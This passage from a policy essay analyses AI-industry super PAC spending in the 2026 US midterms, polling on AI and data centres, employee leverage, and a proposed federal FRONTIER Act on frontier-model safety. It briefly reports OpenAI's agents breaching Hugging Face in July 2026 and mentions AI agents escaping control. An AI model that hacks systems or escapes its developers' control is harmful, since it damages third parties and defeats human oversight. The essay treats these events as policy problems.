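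The best example of a race that money may have decided is the primary of Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Public First spent $1.6 million to help her, and she led by a little more than 1,000 votes on election night, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The advertising saved her seat if it persuaded about 600 people to switch from her opponent, but nobody has measured whether it did.

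### The defeat of Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, was Leading the Future's first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Its Democratic arm spent $8.16 million against him, according to filings, which confirms press reports of about $8 million. The amount spent to help him is less certain. NDTV Profit reports $15 million from Public First, while totals based on filings give $13.2 million. The lower figure fits the Intercept's count of $21.3 million for Leading the Future and Public First combined.

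Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, by about four percentage points. Leading the Future could claim a victory, but Lasher also had endorsements from the governor and the retiring congressman, and a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his campaign.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin wants stricter AI rules, so he has a reason to say the attacks backfired, but KIOS's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) also concluded that the advertising had mostly raised Bores's profile. The effect of Public First's spending is also unclear. It outspent its rival on the race and lost, but its advertisements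 could have helped Bores rise in the polls as much as sympathy over the attacks did.

The result changed little for AI policy in Congress. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on new data centres.

### The retreat from contested seats

After the primaries, the Leading the Future and Public First networks nearly stopped spending. The Intercept found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, 31% of it in competitive races, and still held $34 million. Public First had spent $1.1 million. Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) shows that a super PAC linked to Leading the Future spent another $2.5 million on one Senate race in South Carolina. If the Intercept did not count that money, including it would raise the 5% share to about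 9%.

The Intercept attributes the retreat to the public's hostility to data centres and AI. That may explain Leading the Future's caution, but Public First, which campaigned for stricter rules, had no such reason to hold back and spent even less. Both may have concluded that primaries were a better investment. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) reviewed 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Voters were easier to persuade in primaries, where they can't choose by party.

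Leading the Future did badly in the contested races it entered. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), two super PACs from its network spent $4.8 million in South Carolina trying to save the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Two other Republicans it supported, Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost, as did several Republicans whom Public First supported. Democrats did well across the country, so these losses are weak evidence that AI money repelled voters. Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

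Candidates who win may still disagree with the donors who funded their advertisements. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Public First had also run advertisements for Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026), so both networks could count him as a success. Leading the Future also spent $1.13 million supporting Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who called for "federal guardrails" after his election.

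### Brockman's second $25 million

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, promised Leading the Future $50 million (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*) but gave half. At the end of September, the press reported that Brockman had told staff he did not plan to give the rest, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

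NDTV Profit links Brockman's decision to protests from OpenAI employees after the Bores race. Internal messages obtained for *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) suggest that the subject was already sensitive on 1 June, three weeks before the primary, when another executive gave staff a preview of a post about the company's views on AI policy. Brockman's donations had also become awkward for OpenAI because by September it was asking Congress for binding rules, while its president was known for funding a campaign for light ones.

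The investor Ron Conway, whom some supporters of SB 1047 suspected of influencing its veto, also said in October that he would not donate to Leading the Future again. The group still had millions unspent at the end of October, so the withdrawals did not leave it short of money for 2026. They may matter more in 2028 if other executives expect the same trouble from their employees.

The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, according to The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* (2026). Trump can veto federal bills, so the gift could have bought more influence over AI rules than the advertisements against Bores did, but no public evidence shows that it changed any of his decisions.

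### Can money work when its candidates lose?

A super PAC might influence Congress by frightening lawmakers it never targets. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, as saying that the super PAC Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether. Brad Carson, co-founder of Public First, told NOTUS that his group wanted to assure candidates they could discuss AI policy without fear of being destroyed. Haworth and Carson both oppose Leading the Future and have an interest in describing it as dangerous.

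Leading the Future said its network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, and a lawmaker deciding whether to sponsor a bill would have heard that figure. Its *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows that its main committee had received $50.3 million by the end of that year. Pledges such as Brockman's and money held by the nonprofit could explain the difference.

Even the larger sum, $125 million, would pay for only about 15 attacks on the scale of the one against Bores, at $8 million a race. If 60 members sponsored a bill together, each would have about a 25% chance of being targeted, and less if the network kept some of its money for other purposes. A lone sponsor would face a much higher risk, so safety groups can reduce the threat by recruiting many sponsors before a bill becomes public.

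The cryptocurrency industry is the precedent usually cited. Its super PAC, Fairshake, helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and in 2025 Congress passed a stablecoin law the industry wanted. But Trump also wanted the law, so fear of Fairshake is only one possible explanation for its passage. Brown won a Senate race in 2026, partly by campaigning on voters' unease about data centres.

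Deterrence is difficult to detect because a threat that works never has to be carried out. One way to estimate it is to compare members of Congress who are retiring, and so have no election to lose, with similar members facing re-election. Suppose that the share sponsoring AI safety bills rose from 30% to 40% among retiring members after Leading the Future launched in August 2025, but fell from 30% to 25% among those facing re-election. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the threat reduced sponsorship among members facing re-election by 15 percentage points. Records showing that a member dropped a clause after a donor's warning would be more direct evidence, but no one has yet published such records or such a comparison.

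The evidence so far is mixed. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help, so regulating AI did not end their careers. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress now fear voters more than they fear AI money. But Leading the Future doesn't need a majority to stop a bill, because 41 senators can usually block one, and a few members staying silent may be enough.

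In July 2026, Public First announced $15 million to help a dozen Republicans in Congress whom it considered supportive of AI security and accountability. Votes by these members for a safety bill in 2027 would be evidence of influence only if the members were less supportive before the money arrived.

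## When do voters, workers and accidents move lawmakers?

A member of Congress can risk angering a super PAC if enough voters will reward her for it, but voters can't reward a decision they never hear about. Business influence therefore depends partly on how many people are following the issue.

### Quiet and noisy politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2011) studied the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, as well as political fights over executive pay. Few voters follow takeover law, so organised managers largely got to write it. Culpepper attributed their influence more to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference than to campaign donations. In the last chapter, he states the general rule that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

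Ten years later, Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, wrote that when an issue becomes noisy, voters stop deferring to experts, many of whom work for the companies concerned. Companies may also stop working together. After the financial crisis, when large British banks realised the government would impose harsh reforms, each began to defend its own business model instead of their common interests. Something similar may have happened in AI in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress for binding rules while Meta promoted self-regulation.

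Companies can still win fights that draw wide public attention. Swiss business associations lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, but helped defeat an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small family firms. Culpepper also stresses that the public has limited attention, so voters can discipline politicians on only a few issues at a time.

### Support for regulation and votes for regulation

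Most Americans favoured AI regulation long before it featured in election campaigns. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that in a July 2023 survey of 1,001 voters, 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% did not. The think tank behind the survey favours caution about AI, so the exact figures warrant care, but later polls by news organisations found similar views. This support did not lead to a federal agency.

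Broad public support for a law may not move lawmakers if its opponents are more likely than its supporters to switch candidates over it. Suppose 70% of voters favour an audit law and 30% oppose it. If 2% of supporters and 10% of opponents would switch over the issue, the switchers are 1.4% and 3% of the electorate, so a legislator loses votes by backing the law. If an accident then raised the supporters' figure to 6%, their switchers would be 4.2% of the electorate, and backing the law would gain her votes.

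An open-ended question is the best test of whether people care about AI without being prompted. In July 2026, Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) asked 1,200 adults, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Fewer than 0.5% mentioned advances in computers or technology. Government and poor leadership came first with 28%. Gallup finished interviewing on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed a breach, so few respondents could have been reacting to it.

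The November exit poll gave a very different impression. NBC News reported that 23% of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it "major", together the 56% mentioned at the start. Press accounts disagree about what the question covered. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* says it asked about data centres, while The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it asked about AI and data centres. Either way, the figure can't show how many voters were concerned about frontier models specifically.

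Voters could also call as many issues crucial as they liked. Nearly nine in ten said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor, and about as many said the same of government corruption, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. When voters had to choose one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). Shortly before the election, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that over half of voters called data centres a major factor, but CBS and NBC probably drew on the same interviews, so this may not be separate confirmation. One company, SSRS, conducted the exit polls for a consortium that included the major television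 networks.

Politicians' behaviour is better evidence that data centres have become a noisy issue. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The Republican Senate campaign committee warned that the issue was an "anchor" around the neck of its candidate in Ohio. Both men lost, in a bad year for their party. On the same day, by one count, voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres.

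No governor had to make a similar reversal over safety audits. Data centres have clearly become a high-salience issue in Culpepper's sense, and AI in general probably has too, but there is little sign that voters are following the details of frontier safety law.

### Electricity bills, jobs and extinction

People who oppose data centres mostly have local reasons. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) describes an August 2026 survey in which researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. Environmental damage was the most common concern, at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15%. Another 10% mentioned utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

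Opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This doesn't prove that the issue won votes, because people who had already decided to vote Democratic might have adopted their candidate's view of it.

Jobs worry people too. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of workers feared that technology would make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos allows a comparison with more extreme fears. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the share of Americans who saw a "high risk" of each outcome as AI grows:

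| Outcome | Share seeing a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to decide things without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

One-third of respondents saw a high risk of extinction, which is a lot, but the poll asked about each risk separately, so it doesn't show which one would affect their vote. Extinction also divides the parties more than hacking does. 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans called the risk of extinction high, while majorities of both parties called the risk of hacking high.

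Poll answers about slowing AI depend heavily on the alternative offered. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach over rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans thought the US must develop AI faster than China, even though they also wanted development to slow down. A company opposing an audit bill could quote the CBS finding about China, while a safety group could quote the one about slowing down.

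People can also want government action but disagree about who should act. In the Fox poll, 28% wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26% chose state governments and 24% chose Congress. By October 2026, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Few thought either party was better at handling AI, so a candidate could still try to win voters over on the issue.

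### Groups that want different laws

Organised groups can turn these general worries into pressure on particular legislators. The assessments below are judgements based on each group's aims and resources.

| Group | Main demand | What it can offer a legislator | Possible conflict over an audit bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre opponents | Fewer data centres, or stricter terms for them | Local volunteers and voters from both parties | An audit bill might let construction continue |
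| Unions | Protection of jobs and working conditions | Members, endorsements and campaign money | Construction unions may want data-centre jobs |
| Child-safety groups | Limits on chatbots and online services | Parents' testimony and a cause few politicians will attack | Legislators could pass children's rules and drop the audits |
| Frontier safety groups | Testing, audits and incident reporting | Technical advice, draft text and money from wealthy donors | Few members, and ties to AI companies |

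Unions and child-safety groups worked together in 2025 against the federal ban on state AI laws. To agree on one federal bill, each group would have to decide what to give up for the others.

Data-centre opponents and safety groups are the most awkward partners. A local moratorium on data centres appeals to residents but may only send a project to another state, so it does little to make AI models safer. Much of the money behind stricter AI rules also comes from people who want AI to succeed. Public First receives funds from Anthropic, which needs data centres to train its models. The Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, has received grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Opponents of AI companies may hesitate to trust groups with such ties, though the ties don't make the groups insincere.

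Some politicians combine opposition to data centres with concern about AI safety. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to a local data centre and also called for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. Such an alliance gives safety groups the voters they lack, but it may commit them to a broader halt than they would choose.

### Why a few employees can have more leverage than many voters

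A researcher who knows how to train a frontier model has more leverage over her employer than a voter who dislikes how the company behaves. Few people have her skills and competitors would like to hire her, whereas the voter is one of hundreds of thousands in a congressional district. If 10 of a developer's 100 most experienced researchers left for a competitor, the developer would lose a tenth of that expertise and the competitor would gain it. Employees can also act without waiting for an election.

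In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was reinstated within five days. The episode shows that staff have leverage, but not that they will use it for safety. Many employees owned shares that they could have sold in a planned sale, and the board they overruled had a legal duty to the company's mission rather than to investors.

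Employees turned to politics in 2026, when OpenAI staff objected to the super PAC that Greg Brockman funded. He later withheld a second donation. In a July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees also made a public case for controlling the pace of development. By the autumn, leaders of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. The letter may have encouraged them, but the Hugging Face breach happened in the same month, so nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

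Employees can influence lawmakers indirectly, by changing what their company lobbies for. They can also give legislators facts that would otherwise have to come from the company, such as that a developer skipped a test it had promised in its safety framework. Whistleblower protection is therefore valuable to a regulator with few inspectors. In 2024 journalists published the terms of OpenAI agreements that put departing employees' shares at risk if they criticised the company, and OpenAI then dropped the agreements. California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious risks, and Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal equivalent in 2025.

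Employees' leverage has limits. Those who own shares lose money if a rule delays a profitable product, and people who resign in protest lose their influence inside the company. Employees would also lose bargaining power if AI models took over more of their work.

### What an accident can change

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for an accident that puts a problem on the agenda. In Thomas Birkland's definition, such an event is sudden and rare, causes harm or points to greater harm, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. An industry therefore has little time to influence how the event is presented before legislators react.

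According to Karpf's *Book review*, *Billionaire Backlash*, Culpepper's later book with Taeku Lee, argues that corporate scandals can activate opinions people already hold but rarely act on, especially if the scandal doesn't fit existing party divisions. One of the book's cases is Volkswagen's use of software to cheat emissions tests, which led to billions in fines and renewed scrutiny of the rules, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. Polls have long shown support for AI regulation, which suggests that AI companies face such latent opinion too.

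The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fits the definition fairly well. OpenAI responded to it by pausing part of its training for two weeks, as it announced in August. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the company. In October New York's city council questioned people from AI companies, including former employees, at a hearing on AI risks. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies also became public that autumn, but it reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, so the disclosure can't have caused it.

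Several bills address the kind of harm that the breach exposed. Crowell & Moring describes two, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims sue developers and operators over hacking by AI agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write standards for organisations that use agents. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had already put forward a text in June for other reasons, and the breach strengthened their case. By mid-November none of these bills had become law.

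The Exxon Valdez oil spill helps explain why some disasters produce laws. When the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing about oil-spill liability for more than a decade, partly over whether a federal law should override stricter state ones. Seventeen months later, the president signed the Oil Pollution Act, which had passed both chambers with no votes against the final text. The act required double hulls on new tankers and left states free to impose greater liability.

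In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing more than ten times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled in 1989. The House narrowly passed a bill on offshore drilling, but the Senate never voted on it. Federal agencies tightened drilling rules. Congress later passed a law on how to spend the fines, but none to overhaul drilling safety.

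The size of the disaster therefore can't explain the difference. In 1989 Congress had a familiar proposal ready, and the spill gave members a reason to settle an old dispute. In 2010 many Gulf residents depended on drilling for work and opposed a temporary ban. Republicans won the House that November, and agency action reduced the pressure for a new law.

AI in 2026 shares features with both cases. A draft bill existed before the breach, and preemption was again the main obstacle to agreement. But the president opposed strict rules, and the companies' pauses and voluntary promises could relieve the pressure on Congress, as agency action did in 2010. The breach also killed no one. An oil slick is visible from the air, but the public may never hear of an AI agent's escape unless a company discloses it. A duty to report incidents would therefore create more focusing events, which is one reason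 a developer might resist it.

### Does public anger reach frontier safety?

Public anger could still produce laws about electricity prices, jobs and children while leaving frontier safety as it is. The first votes after the election support this view. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect households from the cost of powering data centres. The bill would also change federal permits for energy projects, so senators had other reasons to support it. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors at the time.

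Laws about visible harm can also satisfy the demand for action. A senator who has voted for lower electricity bills can tell voters that she stood up to the AI industry, and few of them will ask about audits. The lessons that strategists from both parties drew from the election were more about data centres than model safety. One Republican lobbyist told Miller and colleagues that the slogan "beat China" had not resonated where her party needed it. This weakens a standard argument against safety rules but does not create support for any particular rule.

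The breach is the best counterexample, because it made a frontier risk visible. Hacking ranks first in the table of public fears, and a rule against uncontrolled agents would address it directly. Catastrophic risk has also entered campaigns. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won re-election decisively, attacked tech leaders in his victory speech for building bunkers while warning of human extinction, according to NDTV Profit. As an incumbent in a good year for Democrats, he would probably have won without the line, but he evidently didn't think it would lose him support.

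Even if anger about hacking pushes a frontier bill onto the agenda, much of its text will still be decided through quiet politics. Voters may notice whether Congress passes an AI law, but hardly any will notice whether it lets an auditor copy a developer's documents. California's legislators removed outside audits from SB 53 without a public outcry. A sponsor who wants to keep audits in a federal bill could publicly tie them to the breach, so that removing them would look like weakening the response to hacking.

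## Who could block or enable a federal law on frontier AI in 2027?

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require a developer to tell the government within 72 hours if it lost control of a frontier model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026, but by early December they had not agreed on how far it should override state law. Bills that haven't passed die when a Congress ends, so a member would have to reintroduce it in the 120th Congress, which meets in January 2027 with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

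### Whom the bill covers

Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer's duties increase with its size. Each group in the table also has the duties of the groups above it.

| Developer | Threshold | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
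| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly compliance audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a government-licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether its safety measures are adequate |

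The bill goes further than California's SB 53 because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for the frameworks. A developer could pay up to $1 million a day for each violation.

The verifier's test may be easier to pass than it sounds, because safety measures count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $10 billion, would pass if the verifier expected $20 billion of benefits. Safety groups may want a fixed limit on the risk instead.

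The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Ignoring an order could cost a company $10 million a day. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds. Developers may welcome this protection against improvised orders, but a president may dislike being unable to issue them.

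### Three versions of the deal with the states

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft's main exchange is that companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would undergo audits every six months, and states would lose the power to regulate how AI models are built. Both provisions would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

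Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Critics of its preemption clause included the consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its co-chairs said the text "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

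As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

| | June draft | July bill | Trahan's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states lose | Power over how models are built | Power to add duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Only laws less protective than the federal one |
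| For how long | Three years | No expiry date | No full text yet |
| Obernolte's support | Yes | Yes | Not as of 1 December |

The July clause covers fewer subjects than the June draft but is permanent. It targets the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The June draft would also have overridden a California law on disclosing training data. The July clause would probably leave that law in place, because the clause is limited to catastrophic risk.

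The July text also sets no later start date for preemption, so states would apparently lose these powers as soon as the president signed it, while developers would have a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors.

Trahan's outline of 19 November would turn the clause into floor preemption, which lets states set stricter rules than the federal minimum. It would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may advance the new version without Obernolte.

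A federal floor is easy to apply to some rules. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, so the federal 72-hour deadline would replace its own. But if a state required an audit only every two years and let the auditor judge whether the framework was adequate, its rule would be weaker than the federal one on timing and stricter on content for a large developer outside the top group. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which rule is "more protective". Judges probably will, unless the final text settles the question.

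### The rival proposals

The closest rival appeared on the same day as Trahan's outline. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined a SAFE AI Act that would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks. It includes an emergency power to stop dangerous models and is "a floor – not a ceiling", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

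The two proposals are similar enough to merge. Maloy's support shows that a Republican can accept a federal floor, since she praised the outline for leaving room for Utah's own safeguards. Beyer co-chairs a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members and could bring the sponsors together.

Other rival bills, such as Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, differ more. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Crowell & Moring says Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also plans a bill against models that can improve themselves, with criminal penalties for some company employees.

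In the Senate, Democrat Mark Warner has a separate proposal, also called the SAFE AI Act, based on testing by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Democrat Maria Cantwell has published a framework that includes prompt reporting of incidents. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

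These proposals show that many members want a law, but they give each sponsor a reason to wait for a different one. Lieu and Josh Gottheimer, who help lead the Democratic commission that rejected the June draft, both have their own AI bills.

### The votes

Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

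| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Democratic unity is least certain on preemption. House Democrats could lose 41 of their own votes and still pass a bill without Republicans. If 80 of them opposed a version that overrode state laws, the remaining 179 would need 39 Republicans. In the Senate, each Democrat who defected would add one to the four Republicans needed to end debate.

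Congress seems unable to override a veto for now, because a quarter of the 44 Senate Republicans and more than a sixth of the House Republicans would have to vote against their own president. The FRONTIER Act began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte, the most prominent of those Republicans, hasn't endorsed the new version.

### Where each actor stands

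The positions below are on the public record. The assessments of power, salience and what could change an actor's mind are judgements, and the last column gives the main evidence for them.

| Actor | Position | Power | Salience | What could change its mind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump | A "minimally burdensome national standard" | Very high; he can veto | High on state laws, lower on safety | A serious accident, or a law he could present as one national standard | His March framework, quoted by Broadband Breakfast; his voluntary accord with AI companies |
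| Senate Republicans | Divided; Hawley wants compulsory tests | High; 41 can block a vote | Probably low for most | Trump's approval, or pressure from their own governors | Biometric Update; the 2025 fight over state AI laws |
| Incoming committee chairs | Some want to keep AI within their own committees | High; they can withhold a hearing or vote | High on jurisdiction | A bill that gives each committee a share, or pressure from party leaders | Lau and colleagues; Saxena |
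| State officials | Many oppose broad preemption | Medium in Congress, high at home | High | A federal law that keeps or matches their protections | Broadband Breakfast; Keith |
| Leading developers | OpenAI and Anthropic want binding rules; Meta favours self-regulation | Medium to high | Very high | More state laws, or a rule that delays releases | OpenAI's June proposal; the companies' political spending |
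| Trade groups | A single national standard | Medium | High | A federal rule strong enough to replace most state laws | Keith; Hendrix |
| Safety groups | Several support the July bill but want it stronger | Low to medium | Very high | Loss of the audits would turn them against it | Fathom's July statement; Encode AI's praise |
| Civil liberties groups and unions | Against weakening state protections | Medium, through Democrats | High | Federal rules as strong as the best state laws | Keith; Hendrix |

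Trump's position is the hardest to infer, because his actions suggest different views. His White House fought a Utah safety bill written by a Republican, but he signed an order inviting developers to submit models for testing. He may object less to federal tests than to giving states more power. If so, Trahan's floor would make the bill less acceptable to him than the July version.

Obernolte, a Republican, has a graduate degree in AI, and Trump has endorsed him several times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). He could help Trahan more by telling the president that a bill won't cripple American companies than by voting for it in the House.

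Trump could also sign the bill and delay its strictest duty. If he signed it on 1 July 2027, the rules for licensing verifiers would be due in late December. If the Commerce Department licensed the first verifier six months later, the very large developers would have until mid-2029, after Trump's term ends, to hire one. The delay might make him more willing to sign, but for two years no one would be required to check whether the most capable models had adequate safeguards.

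Committee chairs can stop the bill by not scheduling it, even if they don't oppose it. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. After January, Democratic chairs will set the schedule, and they may prefer to start with a Democratic bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, could settle disputes between them. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, has not said whether he wants a joint committee on AI.

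Some state opposition is limited to certain issues. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze. Keith reports that one of them, Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, wants states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, but accepts that catastrophic risks crossing state lines are a federal matter. The July bill already lets states protect children and enforce general laws, but it would stop Utah from enacting the main duties in Fiefia's bill.

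Developers can't veto the bill, but their support could reassure Republicans who worry about harming the industry. The best test of OpenAI's position is the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, which could force a company to withdraw a model. OpenAI's June proposal would not have let the government block a release. If OpenAI publicly accepted the emergency power, other companies would find it harder to call that power unworkable.

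Safety groups have technical knowledge but few votes. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill for using competing verifiers instead of writing one test into law. It also wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom helped develop this kind of verification, so its praise counts for less than praise from a group with no stake in the design.

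### Trading preemption for audits

The most direct route to a federal law is a bargain in which Republicans accept compulsory audits and Democrats accept limits on state law. OpenAI and several trade groups have supported a version of this exchange. The trade group CCIA may also be willing to compromise, although it was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July. Its president, Matt Schruers, wants a consistent national approach and told a Washington panel on 1 December that preemption "for its own sake" isn't the goal.

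A strong federal floor could provide much of that consistency. Suppose a federal audit would cost a developer $20 million a year and each state frontier law costs it $5 million. With three state laws, the developer pays $15 million without a federal law, so it has no financial reason to want one. With nine, it would pay $45 million. A federal floor that left only the two strictest state laws in place would then reduce its costs to $30 million, although a ceiling would reduce them further, to $20 million.

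In this invented example, companies become more willing to accept a floor as states pass more laws. They also gain more from a strict floor than from a weak one, because fewer state laws exceed it. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, proposes a similar solution for different reasons. He wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them, leaving courts to resolve any direct conflicts.

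The sponsors could also offer a ceiling with conditions. The ceiling might override state audit laws only once federal audits had begun, which would close the gap in the July text. Or it might expire after several years, as in the June draft. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", so a time limit alone probably won't satisfy the states.

Trump could block this bargain with a veto, 41 senators could block it with a filibuster, and House Democrats could block it if they thought the sponsors had conceded too much. Trump's position matters most. If he said he would sign a bill with compulsory audits, the sponsors would probably have little trouble finding four Republican senators to support it. If he opposed it, many Republican senators would see little point in angering him over a bill he was going to veto.

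### Attaching it to a bill that must pass

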